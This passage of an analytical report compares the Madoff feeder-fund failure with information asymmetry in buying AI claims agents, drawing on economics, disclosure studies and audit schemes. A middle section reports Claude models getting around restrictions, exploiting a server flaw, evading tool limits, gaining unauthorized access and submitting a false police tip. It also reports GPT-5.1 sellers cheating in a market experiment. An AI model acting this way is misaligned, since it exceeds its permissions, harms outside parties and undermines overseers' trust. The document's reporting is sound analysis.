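Picard's case is much larger and has lasted far longer. He sued in May 2009. The fund, by then in liquidation, settled in 2011, and Lipton and several other managers settled in 2019. Tucker, Noel's estate and others are still contesting the case. They want the judge to rule before trial that Picard cannot recover payments made up to six years before the collapse. He can recover them only if the managers actually knew that Madoff wasn't trading. In 2021 the court refused to dismiss most of the case and found that many of his allegations, if proven,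 would establish that they knew.

The *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (Picard, 2026), filed in April, lists the case among five active feeder-fund actions. The Madoff Trustee's list of recent court filings (2026) includes no new filings in the case between July 21 and August 17, 2026. A ruling for the managers would not show that their due diligence was adequate, since people can check a supplier poorly without knowing that the supplier is a fraud.

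Investing through Sentry also affected what the family could recover. US courts held that investors in feeder funds were not Madoff's customers. They had no accounts with his firm and received no statements from it, so they could not claim directly from the money Picard collected. *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard* (Picard, 2026) puts that money at about $15.4 billion in recoveries and agreements by the end of March 2026. The family had to rely on whatever reached it through Sentry.

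Some investors had withdrawn from the funds before the collapse, at prices that included Madoff's imaginary profits. The funds' liquidators tried to recover about $6 billion of this money. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that bankruptcy law protected those payments (Second Circuit, 2025). The ruling covered about 300 lawsuits (Zigterman, 2025, *2nd Circ. Nixes Madoff Feeder Fund Clawback Suits*). The Supreme Court has since declined to hear the liquidators' appeal (Law360, *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal*). Picard has separate claims against some recipients, but investors who left early have generally done far better than those who stayed.

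### How fees rewarded staying invested

Sentry charged investors 20% of their profits and, from 2004, an additional 1% of their assets each year. On $7 billion with a reported gain of 10%, the performance fee would be about $140 million and the management fee about $70 million. Because the profits were fictitious, the fees ultimately came from clients' deposits.

A hedge fund manager would normally charge such fees himself. Madoff took only commissions on his supposed trades and left the fees to the feeders. Picard's expert witness, the investment manager Amy Hirsch, treats this as a warning sign because Madoff was giving up an enormous income for no obvious reason. The arrangement also gave the feeders a strong motive not to ask him why.

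Withdrawing from Madoff would have cost Fairfield most of the income from its largest fund. Even persistent questioning was risky, because Madoff sometimes closed his firm to new money and let feeders add only limited amounts. A feeder that annoyed him might lose its place. Citco had a similar but smaller incentive, since it received a higher fee for staying in a role that its own staff distrusted.

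A performance fee is meant to align a manager's interests with the client's. Fairfield's fee did so only if the returns were real, and Madoff, whom Fairfield was supposed to check, reported those returns. A consultant paid a share of the savings from an insurer's AI agent would have a similar conflict if the agent's vendor calculated the savings.

### Other feeder funds

Other feeder funds missed the fraud too. The investors whose claims the courts rejected had invested through sixteen feeder funds. One of the largest feeders, Optimal Strategic US Equity, belonged to a hedge fund business of the Spanish bank Santander. Santander had far more resources than Fairfield and a retail reputation to protect, yet its clients had about €2.3 billion at stake with Madoff. In January 2009, the bank offered private banking clients about €1.4 billion in compensation. Later that year, two Optimal funds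 agreed to return about $235 million to Picard.

The two Kingate funds, which raised money mainly outside the United States, took much longer to settle, agreeing in 2019 to pay Picard $860 million. Like Sentry, the Optimal and Kingate funds had well-known service providers, but Madoff's firm kept control of the shares they supposedly owned.

HSBC, whose subsidiaries provided custody or administration to several feeders, went further than most and hired the accounting firm KPMG to review Madoff's operations. In 2006, KPMG identified 25 fraud-related risks. These findings did not oblige anyone to withdraw, and HSBC kept servicing the feeders. KPMG reviewed Madoff again in 2008 but did not expose him.

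### Investors who refused

Some firms avoided Madoff without needing access to his secret records. The French bank Société Générale sent a team to see him in 2003. The team couldn't reconcile his steady returns with a strategy that should sometimes have lost money, and the bank's investment arm put him on an internal blacklist.

Anyone who read *MAR/Hedge* in May 2001 could see Madoff's results compared with those of Gateway, a publicly traded fund that used the same strategy. Gateway's returns were lower and much more volatile. The comparison showed that the strategy alone could not explain Madoff's results, though it didn't prove fraud, since one manager may be better than another.

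Aksia, a New York firm that advises investors on hedge funds, found that Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, worked from a 13-by-18-foot office. The auditor consisted of a partner in his late seventies who lived in Florida, a secretary and one active accountant. Aksia also concluded that the market in S&P 100 options was too small for Madoff's strategy, and it advised its clients not to invest.

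An investor could do the options check with simple arithmetic, by comparing the number of contracts Madoff needed with the number that existed on the exchange. To protect all his shares, he needed options covering their full value. One S&P 100 contract covers 100 times the level of the index, so at an index level of 600 it protects $60,000 of shares. Aksia estimated that the feeders had about $13 billion with Madoff. To cover that, he would have had to buy about 217,000 puts and sell as many calls.

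Aksia's estimate was cautious. If all $74 billion that Madoff claimed to manage in 2007 had followed the strategy, he would have needed more than 1.2 million puts. His claim to trade privately explained why the exchange showed too few contracts, but not which banks had sold him the rest or how they had protected themselves against such large losses.

Harry Markopolos, an analyst whose employer wanted a product to compete with Madoff's, made similar calculations. He took his suspicions to the SEC, first in 2000 and most fully in 2005. His evidence was strong, but he had no power to make Madoff or the banks produce records.

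A common but mistaken theory among other doubters in 2001 was that Madoff was front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price changes they cause. Neither magazine suggested that he wasn't trading at all. An investor did not need to know which theory was right, because a manager who cannot explain his profits is a poor choice in any case.

While the fraud lasted, advisers who refused to invest with Madoff seemed to be missing large gains. At 10% a year, $1 million placed with him would have appeared to grow to about $1.95 million in seven years. Advisers who kept clients out had to justify missing these gains every year without being able to prove that they were fake. Doubts also spread slowly. Picard alleges that Fairfield asked investors who had withdrawn because of concerns about Madoff not to tell anyone else.

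Buyers of AI can use the same kind of arithmetic to check some claims. Suppose a vendor says that its employees spend five minutes reviewing each of the 10,000 payments its agent proposes every day. That would take about 833 hours a day, or more than 100 people working eight-hour days. If the vendor has 30 employees, its claim cannot be true. This method only works for claims that depend on something buyers can count without relying on the vendor's reports, such as staff. The insurer has to test a claim that the agent reads invoices correctly 98% of the time.

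### Ignorance, incentives and reliance on others

Ignorance alone is a poor explanation for Fairfield's failure to detect the fraud. Hirsch found that, as early as 1997, the fund's own records showed trades at impossible prices and volumes larger than the whole market's. She had hindsight, and a busy manager in 1997 would not have searched the records for proof that no trades existed. But Fairfield did not need her analysis to know that something was wrong. If Picard's account of the documents is accurate, it knew that Citco doubted the assets, that Madoff's auditor was tiny and that nobody could name the options counterparties. Its managers could not then have believed that they had verified Madoff, even if they still trusted him.

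Incentives explain why they might have left those questions open. The same explanation fits Citco, which was uneasy but stayed for more money. It doesn't fit the investors, who paid the fees and stood to lose everything, or the SEC, whose staff earned nothing from Sentry.

Reliance on other people's checks better explains the investors' behavior. A family with $1 million in Sentry could not inspect Madoff's office, and it was paying Fairfield partly to do so. Because PwC and Citco were involved, further inquiry seemed unnecessary. But reliance does not explain the behavior of Citco's own staff, who had noticed that nobody was checking the assets. Most plausibly, investors stopped looking because they thought others had looked, and some of those others had doubts but also had reasons to keep the business. Hiring another reviewer on the same terms as Berman would have fixed neither problem.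 The fund needed someone who could get evidence from outside Madoff's firm and stop the investment if none arrived.

One honest answer from the Depository Trust Company could have settled whether Madoff's shares existed. An insurer checking an AI claims agent would need more than one answer, because the agent can run on the promised model and still misread one invoice in fifty. The insurer would have to decide how many such errors it can accept and keep counting them.

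## What AI vendors know and buyers cannot see

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows relevant facts that the other cannot readily learn. Fairfield Sentry's investors faced it with both Madoff, who knew there were no trades, and Fairfield, which, if Picard is right, knew that nobody had confirmed any. An insurer that buys an AI claims agent also knows less than its vendor, but the gaps in its knowledge are of different kinds, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

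### Hidden information, hidden action and credence goods

Hidden information is a fact that is already true when the parties sign the contract but that only one of them knows. Suppose the vendor has tested its agent on handwritten invoices and knows that it misreads one in ten, while the insurer has only seen a demonstration with typed invoices.

Hidden action is conduct after signing that the other party can't observe. Once the vendor has the insurer's business, it might cut computing costs by having the agent read only the first page of a long repair estimate, or by quietly switching to a cheaper model. The insurer could have discovered the trouble with handwriting by testing the agent before signing, but no such test can reveal what the vendor will do next year.

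A credence good is one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after they use it. Medical treatment is a common example, because a patient who recovers may never learn whether it was necessary. An AI agent that handles insurance claims is partly a credence good. If it denies a valid claim and the customer doesn't appeal, nothing in the insurer's records marks the denial as a mistake. Customers have even less reason to report an overpayment.

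McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, describe a similar gap at colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out. Advisers contact the students the software flags. In one example, a composite based on fieldwork in Ontario, a struggling international student gets a reassuring score, and his adviser doesn't know he exists until he fails to register for the next term. Even then, she can't tell whether a meeting in September would have kept him. The researchers also tested six ways of making such scores fairer without access to the model, using 168,550 student records. The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing them, and a college could see its dashboard improve while some students fared no better.

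Hidden problems are easier to discover in a fund than in an AI agent. An investor who withdraws everything finds out whether the money is there, and Madoff's scheme collapsed when clients asked for more cash than he had. An insurer could use a claims agent for years without any similar event that would reveal a problem.

### The market for lemons

"The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, uses the example of used cars to show how hidden information can drive good products out of a market. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

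Suppose half of the vendors of AI claims agents sell a sound product, worth 100 to an insurer and costing 80 to supply. The other half sell a poor one, worth 40 and costing 30. An insurer that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. Vendors of the sound product would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Insurers then realize that anyone still willing to sell at 70 has a poor product, and the price falls to 40. No sound agents are sold, even though each sale would have created a gain of 20 for the vendor and insurer to share.

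The argument assumes that vendors know their own quality, that buyers know how common poor products are but not who sells them, and that nobody can prove anything about a product. It also depends on the share *q* of vendors that are sound. Insurers will pay up to 40 + 60*q*, which equals the sound vendors' cost of 80 when *q* is two-thirds. If the share is higher, sound vendors can afford to stay in the market, and poor vendors are overpaid.

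The insurer can address this problem directly by testing the product on old claims. A sound vendor should be glad to allow a trial, so a refusal is some evidence of a problem. But a trial can miss rare errors and any that the insurer's adjusters don't recognize.

A warranty can work without a trial. Suppose a vendor charges 100 and promises to refund 70 if the agent proves poor. A sound vendor never has to pay the refund. A poor vendor that made the same promise would keep 30, which only covers its costs, when it could have made a profit of 10 by selling honestly at 40. Any refund above 60 therefore makes pretending less profitable than selling honestly. If poor quality comes to light only half the time, the refund has to exceed 120, which is more than the price, and few vendors would offer that.

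Reputation helps if buyers eventually learn what they bought and tell each other. Bernie Madoff had an excellent reputation because his clients could judge him only by the returns he reported. An AI vendor's record is also a weaker guide because it is largely based on model versions the vendor no longer sells.

The market for AI has not collapsed in the way Akerlof described, since most of the insurers in EIOPA's survey already used generative AI. Trials and vendors' reputations may be helping buyers judge quality. It's also possible that many insurers are paying the price of a sound product for a poor one without noticing. That could not happen in Akerlof's used-car example, because his buyers know the odds of getting a bad car.

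### When the buyer never finds out

Trials, warranties and reputations all work less well for credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a standard model of such a market. A customer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while a full treatment costs 6 and fixes both. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer.

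The seller can cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much, or charging for the full treatment after giving the cheap one. A vendor of claims agents might have a small model that can handle simple claims but gets complicated ones wrong, and a large model that can handle both. It could then cheat in the same ways, by sending a complicated claim to the small model, sending a simple one to the large model at a higher price, or billing for the large model while running the small one.

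If sellers compete and care only about their own profit, the model predicts these averages per customer:

| Rule | Price | Customer's gain | Seller's profit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Customer can verify which treatment was given | 3 for cheap, 7 for full | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Seller must solve the problem | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Without rules, sellers always give the cheap treatment. Customers expect this and pay little, half the problems go unsolved, and half the possible gain is lost. Verification helps because, at prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. A vendor that charges a flat fee per claim, however, earns more on every claim it sends to the cheaper model. An insurer should therefore find out how the vendor's profit depends on which model it uses, even if the insurer can't easily verify the model.

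Making the seller responsible for the result has the same benefit in theory, but only if someone can show that the result was bad. Erlei and Meub point out that it is often impossible to prove fraud or negligence by an expert.

They also ran the market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both buyers and sellers. In single encounters, trade mostly broke down unless sellers had to solve the problem or were instructed to value everyone's gains. Over 16 rounds, most buyers entered the market as prices fell, but sellers without instructions to consider others kept cheating. Letting buyers recognize a seller who had treated them badly made little difference, and neither did letting them verify which service they received. The buyers looked at prices and ignored sellers' margins. People in earlier laboratory experiments benefited more reliably from both measures, so the result is mainly a warning to companies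 that plan to let AI agents do their purchasing.

### When neither side knows

The vendor and the buyer may both be unaware of a fault in a model. A model's behavior results from its training, and the company that trained it may learn about a fault only when the model does something unexpected. Madoff's fraud was different because he knew he was lying.

Akerlof's example also changes if vendors know as little as buyers. Suppose every vendor spends 55 on its agent and none knows whether it turned out sound or poor. Insurers pay 70, all the vendors make a profit, and half of the insurers get a product worth 40. Prices don't fall and nobody has lied. A warranty would still compensate an insurer that got a poor agent, but offering one would no longer signal quality, because the vendor wouldn't know whether its agent was sound.

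Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some examples in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on October 9, 2026. They cover four kinds of behavior on real websites and systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, sent a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

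In one case, an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of them was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, suggesting that it might have information about a case. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

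Those 81 days may combine two kinds of ignorance. Until Anthropic noticed the tip, neither side knew. Any delay between then and its call to the police would be a case of ordinary hidden information. A contract can address that by setting a deadline for reporting incidents, but the deadline wouldn't help with the period before the provider notices.

An earlier set of incidents shows how long that period can be. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some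 transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. If a customer had asked on August 1 how many such cases there had been, Anthropic would have answered three in good faith, when there were at least four. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

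These events happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so they don't show how often a customer's agent would misbehave. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This behavior would matter to an insurer whose agent has to stop when a document is missing. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

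A company that doesn't search its records will have no incidents to report, so Anthropic's reports don't show that its models are worse than those of companies that have reported nothing. An insurer learns more by asking how the provider looks for misbehavior, and how much of the model's activity the search covers, than by asking whether any has occurred.

The vendor and the buyer may also each lack information that the other has, as with HubSpot's Breeze. For example, the vendor of a claims agent may know that low-quality photographs cause errors, while the insurer buying it knows only that most of its customers send such photographs.

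### What vendors disclose

Some US state and local governments have tried to reduce the asymmetry by asking every vendor the same questions. Their GovAI Coalition has more than 600 member organizations and publishes a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions about how an AI product works, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Vendors fill it in voluntarily. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed factsheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored each factsheet's disclosure on a three-point scale, then settled their disagreements.

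Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 factsheets got full marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Vendors that did give numbers often didn't say what they had tested. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what questions the test contained or who marked the answers. Others reported business benefits instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, which would have let buyers compare products.

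The scores measure how much vendors wrote, not whether it was true. The coalition also reviews factsheets mainly for completeness. Vendors in the study had chosen to join a disclosure program, so others may well disclose less. But the coalition keeps a public registry of factsheets, and vendors may tell a serious customer more in private.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies hoped to use the document to judge quality and risk, while vendors often treated it as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist at one city said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem.

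Model providers don't disclose much more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed what 13 companies publish about their main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score was 40 out of 100, down markedly from the year before. It also reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14 and published nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

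These scores are a year old, and providers have since replaced the models they describe, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic and xAI, for which the researchers prepared one. A company that submits its own report has more chance to point out what it has published.

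The most encouraging result for business customers in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is that the four companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the other nine. They averaged about five times as many points on the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Business customers may be getting answers because they ask for them, but with only four companies, it could also be that a few firms happen to value openness.

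The best public source on agents is the AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues, whose 30 products are closer to what an insurer would buy. Only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Agent-specific documents matter because a provider's report on its base model doesn't cover the tools and permissions that a vendor adds. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026), a summary of the index, reports that 25 of the 30 disclosed no internal safety test results. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% had replied by publication.

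### Vendors' reasons for withholding information

Vendors most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wouldn't describe its methods because "that's our edge". Another feared that competitors would use public records requests to obtain anything it wrote to a government. These are reasonable grounds for keeping a product's instructions or training techniques out of a public registry, but much weaker grounds for withholding an error rate, since a competitor could learn little from it about how to build the product. They are also weaker when the buyer is a private insurer that can sign a confidentiality agreement.

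*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over TrueAllele, a program that helps link suspects to crime-scene DNA. Defendants asked to see its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In 2015 a California court found the published descriptions of the method and the existing validation studies sufficient. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies himself.

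The defendant in New Jersey could cite FST, a similar program whose code an earlier court had ordered its owner to produce. The code left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA evidence. The documentation didn't mention this omission, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The example shows that a buyer can read an accurate description of a method and still miss an error in the software that carries it out, though it doesn't prove that TrueAllele had a fault.

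Buyers don't necessarily need the code. Cen, Ismael and Zheng argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so someone who can query a system freely and examine records of its use may learn roughly as much as they would by inspecting its inner workings. An insurer could ask to run a few thousand old claims through the agent without seeing the vendor's methods, which would make trade secrecy a poor reason to refuse.

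Security is a better reason to withhold information, within limits. Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked not to be named, and it gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Publishing instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw would be irresponsible. But security rarely requires a company to hide how many incidents it has had, which model was involved or how long it took to notice. The date and the model in the Philadelphia case are public, and neither helps an attacker. Without the details Anthropic left out, outsiders can't check its judgment that the impact was minimal.

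Cost is a plausible excuse for small vendors. Several of those in the factsheet study had ten employees or fewer, and a proper evaluation takes time and expert labor. Yet a vendor that has already measured its product's accuracy can report the figure at almost no cost. If it hasn't, neither the vendor nor the insurer knows how well the product works, and the insurer should do its own testing. The excuse is weaker still for large companies, since correcting an entry in the AI Agent Index would have taken a few hours of work. Stanford HAI attributes the differences in its scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency.

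Some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer questions about a base model's training data because they had no access to it. An honest vendor would say which questions it can't answer and who could answer them. Some vendors instead used the factsheet to limit their responsibility, stressing that performance depends on the customer's data and instructions.

Unlike a defendant in court, who has to show why evidence is needed before seeing it, an insurer can question a vendor before signing without giving a reason, and buy elsewhere if the answers are poor. When a vendor's factsheet is vague, Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using it to start that conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a buyer could ask who does the reviewing, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the software. Agencies without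 the time or expertise for such questions often look for a security certificate instead, although no comparable certificate covers a model's behavior or bias.

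## What certificates and audit reports establish

An accurate audit report can still mislead the people who rely on it, as PwC's misled Fairfield Sentry's investors. A buyer who accepts a certificate or audit report from an AI vendor therefore has to find out what the examiner looked at.

### The parts of an attestation

An attestation starts with a claim, such as "only staff who need claim files can open them". The examiner judges the claim against criteria, which might require the company to review everyone's access every three months. The scope lists the products, offices and suppliers the examiner considered, and the period gives the dates covered. The evidence can range from interviews with employees to tests the examiner carried out. Someone also chose and paid the examiner. The same elements apply to a device's attestation, such as a chip's attestation of the software running on it.

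A clean audit report can be useless to an insurer buying a claims agent. The report may cover the vendor's document-storage product instead of the agent, or cover last year, before the agent existed. The examiner may have read the vendor's access policy without checking the list of people who have access. These gaps aren't dishonest, but the insurer won't learn about them from a badge on the vendor's website.

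### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report covers how a vendor handles customers' data, and only a certified public accountant (CPA) can issue one. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and the vendor chooses whether to include the others. Processing integrity is the closest to an insurer's main worry because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even then, the auditor tests controls, such as a rule that staff review a sample of payments, and doesn't judge whether the agent should have paid a particular claim.

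In a SOC 2 examination, the vendor's managers describe their system and state in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate, and the auditor gives an opinion on this. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* calls this an "assertion-based examination". Because the managers write the description, they have a large say in what counts as part of the system. If they describe the web application but leave out how they change the agent's instructions or its base model, the insurer learns nothing about those changes from a clean opinion.

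A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the vendor promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the vendor has a sensible procedure for doing so. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks when accounts were closed for a sample of people who left during the period. Type II is much better evidence, although it still describes the past.

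Some controls are the customer's responsibility. The vendor might assume that the insurer removes its former employees from the system and sets a limit on automatic payments. The report lists these assumptions, and an insurer that doesn't read the list may be relying on a control it was supposed to operate itself.

The vendor's own suppliers are harder to cover, and an audit can handle them in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the relevant controls at a supplier along with the vendor's. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves out the supplier's controls and tests only how the vendor oversees the supplier, for example by checking that someone at the vendor reads the supplier's own audit report each year. The vendor's managers describe what the supplier does and which controls they assume it has. The inclusive method needs the supplier's cooperation, including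 an assertion from the supplier's managers, and a large model provider has little reason to cooperate for one small customer.

A claims agent can have a clean SOC 2 report even if the examination did not include the company that runs its base model. The insurer can ask for the model provider's own report, but that report may exclude the cloud company and cover different months. It would also deal mainly with security.

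The most useful part of a Type II report is usually the list of tests and results. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that a rushed auditor may rely too heavily on inquiry, which means taking the company's word. A reader can check for this by counting the tests that consisted only of asking someone. A list with no exceptions, the auditor's term for cases in which a control didn't work, is also a reason for caution. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026), written by an accounting firm that reviews these reports, notes that most organizations have some.

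### Certificates written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. To get a certificate, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep checking and improving its procedures. An outside certification body audits these practices. The certificate applies to the management system, so a company can hold one even if its agent makes many mistakes, as long as it has a reasonable process for finding and handling them. The insurer should read the scope statement and the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the standard's controls and justifies leaving any out.

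The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a program called STAR for AI, which is based on a long list of controls for AI systems and mostly covers security and processes. At the first level, a company publishes its own answers to a standard questionnaire. A higher level requires outside certification, so an insurer that hears a vendor is "in STAR" should ask which level.

AIUC-1 comes closest to covering behavior. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, wrote it for agents. It combines security and management requirements with repeated technical tests, in which testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. The company's insurance business could help keep the standard strict, because whoever pays for an agent's failures has a reason to reject weak agents. But that depends on how much of the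 loss the company itself bears, and it also benefits when more vendors seek certificates. Tests for general faults also don't show how well an agent does a specific task, such as applying one insurer's policy wording to water damage.

These schemes mainly suit the vendor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, suppliers that a vendor's SOC 2 report is likely to carve out. The auditors would see confidential material, such as training processes and records of safety decisions, and examine the whole company as well as individual models. They would look at misuse, unintended behavior, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

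Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At the first level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor works with more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit of a model provider depends partly on the provider's honesty.

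They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An ISO certificate normally runs for three years, with lighter checks in between. That may be reasonable for a company's management procedures, but it is far too long for a statement about how a model behaves.

Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that test AI systems or set standards for them, including the company behind AIUC-1, and would probably benefit from more auditing. The proposal is still the most useful of these for an insurer worried about the base model, but the audits it proposes would not cover the instructions and tools that the vendor adds.

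| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Processes, security or model behavior | What an insurer still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | Mostly security, some processes | Whether the agent decides claims correctly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages AI | Processes | How any particular model behaves |
| STAR for AI | An AI or cloud company's controls | Security and processes | How the agent behaves and, at the first level, whether the answers are true |
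| AIUC-1 | An agent and the company behind it | All three | How accurate the agent is on the insurer's own claims |
| Proposed frontier audits | The developer of a leading model | All three | What the vendor has built on top of the model |

### How much a certificate changes the odds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 vendors have seriously deficient security. A certifier passes 95% of the 900 sound vendors (855) and 60% of the deficient ones (60). Of the 915 certified vendors, 60 are deficient, or 6.6%. Learning that a vendor is certified therefore lowers the insurer's estimate of the chance that it is deficient only from 10% to 6.6%.

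If the certifier passes only 10% of the deficient vendors, the calculation becomes 10/865, and the chance falls to 1.2%. This is Bayes' rule. With *D* for deficient, *S* for sound and *C* for certified:

P(*D* | *C*) = P(*C* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*C* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*C* | *S*) P(*S*)]

A certificate's value as evidence depends on how often deficient vendors pass. A buyer can't tell whether a certifier is lax or strict from the fact that 95% of sound vendors pass.

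Collecting more certificates is a slow way to make up for lax ones. Two lax certificates bring the chance down to 4.2%, and an insurer would need five to do better than one strict certificate. These figures assume that the certifiers make their mistakes independently. If the second certifier copies the first one's conclusion, the chance stays at 6.6%.

The rule also shows why an audit's scope matters. Suppose the insurer is worried about vendors whose agents misread invoices. A security auditor doesn't test for that, so those vendors pass at the same 95% rate as the others. Certification therefore doesn't change the chance that a vendor has the problem, however strict the auditor is about security.

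A missing certificate can be more informative than a certificate. With the lax certifier, 40 deficient vendors and 45 sound ones fail, so a vendor that applied and failed has a 47% probability of being deficient. That probability holds only for vendors that applied. A new company may lack a certificate because it hasn't had time to get one.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

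A buyer can't tell from a certificate how often the certifier passes deficient companies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured something close to this rate in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator.

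The system had good formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average payment, among plants that reported one, was 24,000 rupees (about $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

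The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

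At plants that still hired their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, whereas the engineers found 59% above it when they re-checked. The auditors put 73% of readings just under the limit, compared with 19% for the engineers. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted.

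These results allow a rough version of the earlier calculation. At plants that hired their own auditors, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and the auditors passed roughly 65% of those (28.8 out of 44.3 percentage points). Under the new arrangement, auditors passed about 14% of the readings that were over the limit. Assuming that auditors never failed a legal reading, the chance that a reading reported as legal was illegal fell from about 34% to 8%. These real auditors' pass rates are close to those in the example, where the lax and strict certifiers passed 60% and 10% of deficient vendors.

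Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution when the plant had not chosen it. So honest auditors replacing dishonest ones can't explain the change. An insurer that checks only an auditor's reputation could miss this, because the same auditor may be strict with one client and lenient with another.

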